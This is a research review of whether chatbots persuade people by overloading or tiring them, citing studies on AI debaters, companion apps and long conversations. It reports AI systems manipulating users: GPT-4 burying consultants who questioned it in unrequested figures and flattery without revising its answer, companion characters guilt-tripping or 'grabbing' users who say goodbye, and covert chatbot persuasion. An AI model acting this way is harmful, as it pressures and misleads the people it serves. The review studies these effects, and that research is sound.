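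*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which chatbots argued for election candidates. When the researchers stopped the chatbots from using facts and evidence, their persuasive effect fell by more than half, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. This is stronger evidence that factual content matters, but removing facts also makes a conversation easier to follow, so the result doesn't rule out overload as an explanation.

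Instructions to use facts made the strongest persuaders less accurate. The table gives the share of claims that the fact-checking rated as accurate.

| Model | Told to use facts | Other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

When told to use facts, that version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and fewer than ten otherwise. A model that has to keep producing evidence may run out of true and relevant claims.

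The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive once they controlled for the total number of claims. They also told one model to make up facts. This didn't make it more persuasive, but the test was weak because the instruction raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

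Chatbots may now be making more claims per message. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested a newer model with the same persuasion instructions as the 2025 experiments and 60 of the same issues. The model made 2.01 checkable claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the 2025 experiments. The paper attributes the increase mainly to the newer model, although it didn't compare models directly.

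### Slowing an AI to human speed

The best evidence on overload comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and several AI models tried to persuade members of the public by text chat. The debaters chose the ten policy issues, and the researchers paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000.

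The AI still won. Forty-three of the debaters came back for coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they lost again. The researchers also ran a version of the AI limited to replies about as short and as slow as the debaters' own. The last column of the table shows how many points each persuader fell short of the unrestricted AI on a 100-point scale.

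| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds before replying | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 points |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 points |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 points |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | None |

The restricted AI did no better than the coached debaters. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, while the unrestricted AI made about 37. Both versions averaged just over six exchanges, so the restricted AI made roughly two claims per reply and the unrestricted AI made nearly six, which may be more new claims than a reader can hold in working memory at once.

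Readers didn't have to hurry, though. The replies stayed on the screen, and the chat closed only after four minutes of inactivity. A person who reads 240 words a minute would finish a 294-word reply in about 75 seconds and could then think of an objection, but readers may not have used that time. Someone who waits a minute and a half for a debater's answer has nothing to read in the meantime and may go over the argument again, whereas the unrestricted AI replied without that wait.

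Hackenburg and colleagues favour the explanation that the AI is more persuasive because it supplies more information. When they restricted that information, people's ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points each, while ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood fell by only 6 or 7. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. If the AI persuaded people by tiring them with long text, the number of words should have mattered at least as much. But a statistic is harder to evaluate than a pleasantry of the same length, so the number of claims could also be the better measure of cognitive load.

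The restriction also raised people's ratings of how human their partner seemed by 7.5 points. The researchers hadn't told participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI, so many must have guessed. If Tomaino is right that people argue more with a partner they take for human, the restricted AI may have lost some of its persuasive power because people argued back more, regardless of what its messages contained.

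### Why false claims don't settle the question

Participants in the debater experiments were bad at spotting falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Across 13 groups of conversations, the total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

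Most people can't tell from memory whether a figure about British housing policy is right, even when they are fresh. People who had time to think might have caught the errors, but missing them isn't necessarily a sign of overload. If the insurance chatbot tells a customer that one household in five claims for accidental damage each year, and the customer believes it, then buying the cover is a reasonable response to a false figure.

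A better test would be whether people notice more false claims when the claims arrive slowly. If overload keeps people from noticing the AI's errors, they should have caught a larger share of them from the restricted version. If the errors are just hard to recognise, a slower pace would help only if people could also look things up.

How long persuasion lasts offers another clue, because the elaboration likelihood model holds that opinions formed without much thought fade sooner. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the AI's long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to counterargue. They therefore expected its effects to fade faster than those of human persuaders, but did not find this when they recontacted participants five to ten months later.

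| Effect on opinion | Right after the chat | Months later | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 14% |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | 5% |

This is only weak evidence against overload. Given the margin of error, the later AI effect may have been anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 points, or about 3% to 26% of the original effect. The range for human persuaders is from nothing to about 26%, so either effect could have faded faster, or both could have faded at the same rate. A small lasting effect from one conversation is also weak evidence of what repeated conversations would do.

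The AI's advantage was smaller among people who knew more about the issue before the conversation. It was 5.4 points for people at the 75th percentile of knowledge and 7.0 for those at the 25th. Both explanations predict this, because knowledgeable people have objections ready and find the material less demanding, and they also have less to learn from it.

### One message or a whole conversation

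If people resist by arguing, giving them a chance to reply might make them harder to persuade. If they need to think about an argument before they can accept it, a conversation might make them easier to persuade. Argyle and colleagues tested this in two experiments in 2024, one about immigration with 1,862 Americans and one about schools with 1,819. GPT-4 tried to move people away from their starting opinion in one of four ways:

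- a single message with general arguments
- a single message tailored to the person
- a six-turn conversation in which it argued its case
- a six-turn "motivational interview", which asked people to find their own reasons to change

Most of these approaches moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 points out of 100. The conversations were no more persuasive than the single general message, and the interview was often the least effective. Argyle and colleagues conclude that persuasion theories that emphasise elaboration may need revision.

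In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message with one model, and 52% more with another. This may be compatible with the result of Argyle and colleagues, although Hackenburg and colleagues describe the two as contrasting sharply. An increase of 41% to 52% on an effect of 2.5 to 4 points is about 1 to 2 points. Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 points or more, so they could have missed such an increase.

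The content of the conversations may also explain part of the difference. Argyle and colleagues checked that the core arguments were much the same in all four groups, whereas a nine-minute chat in the 2025 experiments had room for far more material than a 200-word message. The motivational interview supplied no new information or arguments, and it persuaded least. This fits the view that a conversation persuades by delivering more reasons and that turn-taking alone adds little.

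The experiments provide limited evidence about counterarguing because people in the conversations could object, but the chatbot could answer their objections. The two effects might have cancelled out, leaving conversations and single messages about equally persuasive.

### Flooding people who check an answer

A study of management consultants suggests that people who question a chatbot's answer, as safety advice tells them to, may get a flood of material in return. The consultants, from Boston Consulting Group, used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports that 72 of the 244 consultants tried to check the model's answers. The researchers recorded 4,339 prompts.

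Walsh reports in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* that GPT-4 usually defended its original recommendation when the consultants asked for clarification or pointed out problems. It first added statistics and analysis that supported its conclusion. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be open, but didn't change the recommendation. After further questions, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the user. Steven Randazzo, one of the researchers, said that the person is either persuaded or "just simply beaten down enough" to accept the answer.

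Those are different outcomes, and the published summaries don't show how often either occurred. The researchers classified what GPT-4 wrote, and the summaries mention no comparison group that received shorter answers. Some of the extra material was a natural response to consultants who asked the model to justify its figures. The tactic is more worrying when nobody asked for the material. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes large volumes of unrequested data that could overwhelm users.

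The study is better evidence that flooding happens than that it persuades people. It also tested GPT-4, which developers have since replaced with much stronger models. Still, it shows that a chatbot can flood people without anyone planning it, since the consultants wanted a correct answer and nobody had told the model to wear them down.

The insurance customer might ask why the more expensive plan is worth the money and receive twelve figures about burst pipes, repair costs and claim rates. Checking them all would take longer than checking the original claim. If the customer gives up and buys the plan, the insurer makes the same sale as if the figures had convinced them.

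### Small tests of load itself

Unlike the studies above, *Trust in AI Under Pressure* (De Marco, Indraccolo and colleagues, 2025) gave people a separate task to occupy their minds. Participants faced 36 dilemmas about entertainment, practical matters such as law and medicine, and moral questions. Each dilemma came with one answer attributed to an expert AI and another to a human expert, with the labels assigned at random. One group had to remember eight digits during each dilemma, and the other had no memory task. The group with the digits trusted the AI more.

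This was a conference poster, and its abstract gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the effect. Random answering is also a simpler possible explanation than trust. Suppose people without a memory task chose the AI's answer 40% of the time. If remembering digits made a quarter of the other group answer at random, that group would choose it 42.5% of the time, even if nobody's opinion of AI had changed. To rule this out, the researchers would need to know whether people under load chose the AI's answer more than half the time, or whether load also made them less consistent.

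Trusting an AI more than a human expert is also different from failing to notice its mistakes. Glinkowski's bachelor's thesis, *Too Distracted to Think Straight?* (2026), directly tested whether people notice such mistakes. Participants judged whether AI-written statements were true, either straight away or after extra tasks such as reversing the word order of a sentence. They were less accurate and less confident after several extra tasks, but a single task made no significant difference.

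However, these participants were personas simulated by a language model, so the thesis isn't evidence about people. A language model may do worse after extra tasks because its instructions are longer and more confusing, which has little to do with human working memory. Glinkowski warns against treating the results as direct evidence of how young adults behave. The simulated users in Pilli and Nallur's experiments were also a poor guide to real users.

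Difficult writing is another possible source of load. *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?* (Carrasco-Farré, 2024) compared arguments by Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus with arguments by people. The AI's arguments had more complex grammar and a wider vocabulary, yet they were equally persuasive. Earlier research had mostly found that easier text persuades better, so the AI's arguments may have had other strengths that made up for the difficulty. The study scored difficulty by applying formulas to the text and didn't measure how hard readers found it, so it doesn't show that complicated writing weakens resistance.

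### How to tell overload from reasons

What would help the customer depends on how dense messages persuade. If they persuade by giving reasons, shortening them would leave people less informed, and the way to deal with false claims is to correct them. If they persuade by keeping people from thinking of objections, a slower chatbot could give people the same information and leave them better able to judge it.

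Hackenburg and colleagues say they can't tell from their data from the debater experiments why more claims persuade more. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular person. In either case, the claims would persuade by giving reasons. People might also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them. That would be a cue in the elaboration likelihood model, and it can work on people with plenty of attention to spare.

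Three changes to the debater experiment would help separate these explanations.

| Change | If claims work as reasons | If claims crowd out objections | If the number of claims is a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same claims, with pauses between them | Little change | Less persuasion | Little change |
| Same number of claims, but weaker ones | Much less persuasion | Slightly less persuasion | Little change |
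| Short, slow chat plus digits to remember | The same or less persuasion | More persuasion | Little change |

The last change is the most direct test, because the digits add load without adding any reasons. If the unrestricted AI is more persuasive because people are too busy to object, then the digits should give the restricted AI much of the same advantage. Researchers would have to check that people were still reading the messages, because someone who skips an argument can't be persuaded by it.

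They would also need both strong and weak arguments, since load should have opposite effects on the two. Each kind of argument would be tested with and without digits to remember, making four groups. Judging by the margins of error in the debater experiments, about 1,200 conversations per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a little over three points between load's effect on strong arguments and its effect on weak ones. That is about 4,800 conversations in total, which is easily feasible given that the debater experiments and their follow-ups included almost 19,000.

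## Do long conversations wear users down?

Companion apps often answer a goodbye with an appeal to stay, and in one experiment the most effective appeal kept people chatting about 80 seconds longer. The evidence that long conversations make people easier to steer is much weaker. Large experiments on mental exhaustion have found small effects or none, and nurses who had worked for six and a half hours judged calls much like nurses who had just started. When an AI tried to influence people's answers throughout a ten-question quiz, its influence shrank as the quiz went on.

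To exploit tired customers, a company would need a way to keep them talking, and they would have to become easier to influence as they talked. Either could be true without the other. A chatbot might keep people talking for an hour without impairing their judgement, and a long insurance form might exhaust people even though nobody meant to prolong it.

### Appeals at the moment of goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied apps that offer friendship, romance or emotional support from an AI character. Some users say goodbye before closing the app. They did so in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those with Flourish, a wellbeing app. The share rose with the length of the conversation and eventually passed half. A goodbye signals that the user is about to leave while the app can still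 reply.

To find out how apps use that chance, the researchers had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a character and then said goodbye. They did this 200 times on each of six apps. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply to the goodbye was emotionally manipulative.

| App | Goodbyes that drew a manipulative reply |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
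| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

In about a third of the manipulative replies, the character complained that the user was leaving too soon. In others, it suggested that it would suffer, demanded an answer, or hinted at something worth staying for. In 13% of the manipulative replies, it tried to restrain the user, for example by grabbing their arm.

De Freitas and colleagues conclude that some platforms actively exploit farewells, but their audit can't establish intent. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and Character.ai advertises that its users create characters themselves. A character written as a jealous lover will probably object to goodbyes whatever the company intends. The result for Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without objecting. Flourish is a public benefit corporation,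 a company with a stated social purpose, and it sold no premium extras at the time.

The researchers then tested whether such replies work. They had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4, and then told them to say goodbye. Jessie answered with a neutral goodbye or with one of five replies taken from the audit. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

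| Jessie's reply | Average time before leaving | Further messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Complains that it's too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

De Freitas and colleagues report that manipulative farewells increased engagement by up to 14 times. The multiple is large because people who received a neutral goodbye sent almost no further messages. In absolute terms, the most effective reply added about three messages, which is unlikely to wear users down.

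Many who wrote back were still trying to leave. In 75% of the 250 conversations the researchers read, the person repeated that they were going, and in 43%, the person was polite about it. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed when Jessie had one more thing to say. Anger helped explain why people replied to the other appeals, often briefly, to rebuke Jessie. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the extra messages.

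The researchers told these participants when to say goodbye, so they hadn't decided to leave on their own. Someone with a train to catch might have ignored Jessie, but a lonely person who had talked to the same companion every night for a year might have stayed much longer.

### Answers that leave something out

A chatbot can also prolong a conversation by giving an incomplete answer. Yamamoto (2024), in *Suggestive answers strategy in human-chatbot interaction*, took the idea from television cliffhangers. He analysed data from 282 people in Japan who used a chatbot to form opinions on topics such as a carbon tax and limits on whaling. One version only answered questions. Another added to its first answer a one-line summary of what a supporter and an opponent might think. A third mentioned that some people would be in favour and others against, without saying why.

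| Version | Time per topic | Questions asked | Share of known perspectives that people covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 567 seconds | 3.56 | 42.1% |
| Both opinions summarised | 532 seconds | 3.54 | 47.1% |
| Both opinions only hinted at | 680 seconds | 4.27 | 47.0% |

Yamamoto concludes that hints led people to consider more perspectives, because the difference from plain answers was statistically significant for hints but not for summaries. But people who read summaries covered as many perspectives on average as people who got hints, and finished two and a half minutes sooner. The hints may have made people work for something they could have read in two sentences. That work might have helped them remember it, but the study didn't measure memory.

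The hint and Jessie's "one more thing" both rely on curiosity about missing information. Yamamoto used that curiosity to encourage critical thinking, and participants who got hints wrote longer opinions than those who got plain answers.

### Who gains from a longer chat?

Companion apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases, all of which bring in more when people stay longer. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai showed advertisements at the time of the audit. De Freitas and colleagues also say that the companies behind many companion apps boast of session lengths that rival those of gaming platforms, although the apps lose many of their users in the long run.

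Training can have a similar effect even if no one plans it. If developers train a model to give the replies people prefer, it may learn to flatter users and agree with them, and users may talk to it for longer as a result.

An insurer has less reason to want a long chat. Every reply uses computing power, and a bored customer may leave before buying anything. A longer chat is more profitable only if tired customers accept enough bad offers to make up for those who give up. The incentives of companies that run general assistants such as ChatGPT are harder to judge. A subscriber who pays a flat fee costs the company more the longer they chat, but may also be more likely to renew. De Freitas and colleagues deliberately excluded general assistants from their audit.

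Users may also quit an app that pressures them to stay. The researchers showed 1,137 people a goodbye and a reply from a fictional companion app, then asked how likely they would be to stop using it, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 46 after a neutral reply, 74 after the character grabbed the user's arm, 70 after it said it existed only for them, and 43 after it said it had one more thing to tell them. This last reply, which kept people longest, did not measurably increase their intention to quit, although they rated it as more manipulative than the neutral one. Fear of losing customers may therefore discourage companies from using crude appeals but not the most effective one. However, these were stated intentions about an imaginary app, and people may behave differently with a companion they like.

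### Five minutes or fifteen

De Freitas and colleagues also tested whether a longer conversation makes a manipulative goodbye more effective. They had 1,160 people talk to the companion for either 5 or 15 minutes before saying goodbye. The companion then either answered neutrally or said it had one more thing to say.

The hook worked equally well after the short chat and the long one. Judging by the published test statistics, the extra ten minutes changed its effect on the number of messages by at most about a fifth in either direction. People were also about equally curious after either chat.

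This is the most direct evidence on whether length makes people easier to influence, but it covers only a small part of the question. Fifteen minutes of pleasant conversation tires few people. Tiredness would also give people a reason to leave, so it could have offset the effect of any growing attachment to the companion. And deciding to chat for another minute has far smaller consequences than deciding about insurance.

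### Ego depletion

The theory of ego depletion, which Roy Baumeister and colleagues introduced in 1998, would explain why a long conversation might weaken resistance. If self-control runs down with use, then after forty minutes of comparing premiums the insurance customer would have less of it left to resist saying yes just because it is easier.

In the standard experiment, half of the participants start with a task that requires self-control, and the others start with an easier version. Everyone then does a second task that requires self-control. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) recall in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications* that their own analysis of published studies found an effect of 0.62 standard deviations. Another team found signs that small studies had inflated the results, and after correcting for this, it estimated an effect close to zero.

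Three large projects then repeated the experiment in many laboratories. Martin Hagger and colleagues coordinated the first, *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016). In the second, *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021), participants began with the Stroop task, in which people name the colour a word is printed in and ignore the word itself. For the third, *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021), Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues asked experts on ego depletion to propose the tasks. In some laboratories, people crossed out the letter "e" according to easy or complicated rules and then tried to solve impossible puzzles. In the others, they wrote a story with or without difficult restrictions and then answered questions that called for careful estimates.

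| Project | Laboratories | Participants | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagger and colleagues | 23 | 2,141 | 0.04 |
| *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* | 12 | 1,775 | 0.10 |
| Vohs and colleagues | 36 | 3,531 | 0.06 |

Only the effect of 0.10 was statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.62, a randomly chosen depleted person would do worse than a randomly chosen rested one about 67% of the time. If it were 0.10, that would happen about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

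Defenders of the theory say the tasks may not have depleted anyone. Dang (2016), in a commentary on the first project, pointed out that the original letter task had people form a habit of crossing out every "e" and then break it, but the replication skipped the habit-forming step. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, argue that the project by Vohs and colleagues provides no evidence either way.

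The results of that project are a little less clear than they look in the table. Vohs and colleagues excluded 30% of their participants under rules they had set in advance. With everyone included, the effect rose to 0.08 and became statistically significant. It was also larger among people who said they felt tired. But in the planned analysis, the data were four times more likely if depletion had no effect than if it had an effect of around 0.3, the size the researchers had chosen as a realistic alternative.

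Experts find it hard to deplete people on purpose, so a company can't count on a chatbot doing it by accident. But an hour of difficult decisions might tire people more than crossing out letters does, so it also helps to look at people who make decisions all day.

### Judges, doctors and nurses

Decision fatigue is the proposed decline in the quality of people's decisions after they make many in a row. The most famous example comes from a study of Israeli parole hearings, *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011), in which Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso divided each day into three sessions separated by food breaks. Judges ruled in favour of about 65% of prisoners at the start of a session and almost none by the end, and the share returned to about 65% after the break. Refusing parole keeps the prisoner where they are, so the pattern looks like a growing preference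 for the status quo. The data covered more than 1,000 decisions by eight judges, according to Columbia Business School's *How extraneous factors impact judicial decisionmaking* (2011).

The drop in approvals is probably smaller than it looks. Sessions varied in length, so the figures for the end of a session are based on few cases, and National Geographic's *Justice is served, but more so after lunch* notes that approvals didn't quite fall to zero on most days. The order of the cases may also matter. If judges put off long cases until after a break, the last cases before it will be short, and prisoners in short cases may have had little chance anyway. And since the judges ate during their breaks, the pattern could be due to either tiredness or hunger.

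The same difficulty affects much larger datasets. Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians*, analysed two million visits to Israeli army doctors. Doctors gave sick leave at 12.4% of visits around eight in the morning and 8.0% around four in the afternoon. The share of patients they sent to the emergency department rose from 2.3% at eight to 3.0% at four, with a peak at noon and a dip after lunch. Neither antibiotic prescriptions for colds and similar infections nor X-rays for back pain showed a consistent trend, although Gutman and colleagues had chosen both because earlier research linked them to decision fatigue.

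Gutman and colleagues think doctors grant less sick leave as the day goes on because they are tired and it saves effort, but the decline may also occur because soldiers who wake up ill go to the clinic first thing in the morning. The fatigue explanation is also very flexible. Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions*, define decision fatigue as a gradual shift towards decisions that take less mental effort, and expected tired doctors to prescribe more antibiotics because it is the easier option. By that reasoning, a tired doctor might also grant a soldier sick leave to avoid an argument, so researchers could have attributed a rise in sick leave during the day to decision fatigue too.

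Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) dealt with both problems in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*. They studied nurses on a Swedish medical helpline, who rate how urgently each caller needs to see someone. Before they had access to the data, they committed to the predictions that tired nurses would more often give their own most common rating for a given type of complaint, and would give higher ratings overall to be safe.

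The researchers' best comparison was between nurses on two shifts that overlapped in the early afternoon. By then, morning-shift nurses had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while afternoon-shift nurses had worked for just over half an hour and taken about four. The helpline assigned calls to both groups in practically random order, so differences between patients couldn't explain differences in ratings. The researchers also compared busy runs of calls just before and just after a break.

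The data supported neither prediction. In every main test, they were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue made no difference as if it had the predicted effect. The full dataset has 231,076 calls, but these tests used only about 9,600 from the shift overlap and 4,900 from around breaks. Those samples still gave the tests a good chance of detecting an effect half as large as one found in an earlier study of surgeons. The surgeons scheduled operations for about 40% of patients at the start of a half-day shift and 20% at the end.

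When Andersson and colleagues analyzed their pilot data by time of day, as many earlier studies had done, they saw a pattern that could be mistaken for decision fatigue. This shows how easily changes in the mix of patients over the day could produce such results, though it doesn't prove the earlier studies wrong.

### What tired people fall back on

Each nurse's usual rating is a kind of default that she formed herself, while an insurance customer who says yes to the current plan accepts an option the insurer put forward. Nurses also have training and regular breaks, so customers might tire faster.

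Rational inattention, the theory behind the nurse study, does make a prediction about customers. Tiredness, like load, makes it harder to study the alternatives, so people should rely more on what they already believed. Tiredness would therefore help an insurer only with customers who already trusted it. Tired customers who believe that insurers usually offer a fair renewal would keep the plan more readily, while those who believe that insurers overcharge loyal customers might refuse it without reading the details.

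Testing this in a chatbot would require varying the order of the questions as well as the defaults. For example, an insurer's chatbot could ask ten questions about cover in random order and randomly select which answer to present as the current or recommended one. If customers tire, the gap in choices between those shown different presets should grow towards the end. Counting how often people accept the presets isn't enough, because if the questions about the least important extras always came last, customers would accept more presets at the end even if nobody were tired.

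### Persuasion from one turn to the next

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their opinion after every message from GPT-5. About half of the people hardly changed their opinion. The others shifted a lot early on and then partly drifted back. If conversations persuaded people by wearing them down, opinions should instead hold at first and give way later.

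Most of these conversations had only four turns, which is too few to tire anyone. The analysis covered 84 people, and its method sorts people into separate groups even if they differ only by degree. Still, the analysis suggests that much of the persuasion in a short chat happens near the beginning, so a longer chat wouldn't necessarily add much.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer series of persuasion attempts. Participants took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Most had a chat partner, either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for successful persuasion. On each question, the partner argued for either the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random.

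| Partner argued for | Followed Claude | Followed a person |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| The wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |

On the first question, people followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed human partners. That lead shrank by about one point per question, to roughly four by the tenth. The influence of human partners didn't change. DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model the researchers tested later, started with a smaller lead, which shrank at a similar rate.

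Claude's influence fell mainly on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. The share of people who followed it fell by 1.6 percentage points per question when it argued for the wrong answer and by 0.5 points when it argued for the right one, though the smaller decline could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues think people learned that Claude was unreliable. People who stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it followed Claude less afterwards (60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%). People who had the same experience with a human partner followed the partner about as often as before.

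Tiredness might also explain part of the decline, but only if it made people stop reading. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and human partners about 14, so people had more of Claude's text to skip. But skipping it would have meant missing good advice as well as bad, and participants kept following the good advice nearly as often as before. If anything, they seem to have become better at recognising bad advice.

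They had unusually good opportunities to learn this, because Claude was wrong about half the time and the researchers had warned them that their partner might not be helpful. But an insurance chatbot might give correct information for 39 minutes and then make one recommendation that mainly benefits the insurer. The customer would have had no reason to become suspicious, and the earlier good answers might have made them more trusting.

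### Tired, trusting or used to saying yes

After a long conversation with a chatbot, people may be more tired, but they may also trust it more, be in the habit of agreeing with it, or know more about the subject. Tiredness, trust and habit could make the insurance customer more likely to keep a bad plan, while knowledge should make it less likely. If these effects cancelled out, an experiment comparing short and long chats would find no difference.

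Researchers could separate the effects of tiredness, trust, knowledge and habit by changing what happens just before the customer decides. A half-hour break should help a tired customer but leave trust and knowledge mostly unchanged, so rules on breaks would solve only part of the problem. Handing the customer over to an unfamiliar chatbot should remove much of the trust but leave the customer just as tired. To test for habit, the chatbot could ask "Shall I switch you to the new plan?" instead of "Shall I keep your current plan?" A customer who says yes out of habit would then switch.

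Conversations spread over several weeks separate tiredness fairly well from other possible influences, because people recover between sessions while trust and habit can build up. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, followed 770 Italians who each had four chats with the same AI model, a week apart. Each person discussed climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics, and kept to that topic in all four chats. After each chat, they rated how strongly they still held their original position.

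Most people's convictions changed little over the four weeks. People who trusted AI models more reported larger changes of opinion, as did people who were more agreeable or more outgoing. So did people who enjoy thinking hard, which doesn't fit the idea that chatbots mainly persuade people who avoid it.

The study probably understates how much repeated conversations could affect users. For the first three rounds of every chat, the website offered participants ready-made replies that questioned the AI, such as asking whether it was sure. Only 814 of the 2,545 people invited completed all four sessions, and those who found the chats tiring may have been among the first to drop out. Everyone talked to an AI, so the researchers couldn't tell whether these changes would have happened over the four weeks anyway. The link with trust is a correlation, so it doesn't show that the conversations made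 anyone more trusting.

People also tend to have firmer opinions about climate change than about the right excess on a home insurance policy, so someone who keeps their view on climate change through four conversations may still change their mind about the excess in one.

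## How far laboratory findings carry over to real AI use

A chatbot that covertly argued against people's views for eight weeks moved them by about one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved people by 21 points. Most laboratory experiments resemble the open conversation, so they probably overstate how much chatbots change political opinions in daily life. They don't necessarily overstate how much a chatbot can influence a customer who has to say whether they will renew.

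None of the experiments on cognitive load described so far took place during ordinary AI use. The best available evidence on whether their findings carry over comes from research on related questions, such as whether chatbots change what people buy or donate. Six differences between the laboratory and ordinary use matter most.

| | In most experiments | In ordinary use | Effect on laboratory results |
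|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Researchers choose the topic | People raise topics themselves | Overstated for politics, less so for choices everyone must make |
| Stakes | Imaginary, or about £1 | A year's premium, or a job | Probably overstated |
| Freedom | Pay keeps people in the chat | People can leave or ask elsewhere | Overstated |
| Time | One session | Months | Overstated for lasting opinions, perhaps understated for repeated contact |
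| Load | Digits, letters or dots | Tiredness, worry, interruptions | Could be either |
| System | A fixed script, or orders to persuade | Adaptive, but usually without such orders | Understated for a determined company, overstated for a neutral assistant |

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a custom-built chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. The third did too, and then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

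| | Shift in attitude | Equivalent on a two-option policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

If the groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison of two groups would have a margin of error of about 0.085 standard deviations, or less after adjusting for people's starting views. The true effect of the covert arguments may therefore have been zero or about three times the estimate, but either way it was far smaller than the effect of the open conversation.

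Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force users into openly persuasive conversations. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, likewise distinguish between receiving a message and accepting it. Put simply:

average effect = share of people who receive the message × effect on those who receive it

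Suppose the policy came up with only 5% of users and the chatbot moved each of them by 21 points. The average effect across all users would be about one point, the same as if the chatbot had discussed the policy with everyone and moved each person by one point. In the first case, a company that wanted to influence users could increase the average effect by having its chatbot raise the subject more often.

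The two groups differed in more than exposure. One chatbot hid its purpose and spread its arguments over weeks, while the other was open about its purpose and made its case in one conversation. That conversation also came after the eight weeks, so its effect had less time to fade. In the large British experiments on AI persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. At that rate, a 21-point effect would shrink to about 8 points, still well above the covert effect.

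Getting people's attention also costs money. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, considers attention harder to get than persuasive arguments. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, including the price of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional campaigning, which is a useful saving for a campaign but not a revolutionary one.

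### Why insurance may differ from politics

Experiments assign what participants see, whereas chatbot users choose which topics to raise and can use one for eight weeks without mentioning economic policy. This difference mostly disappears when a default is part of a step that users must complete. Everyone who renews their insurance through a chatbot reaches the renewal question and sees the preset option, as every participant does in an experiment.

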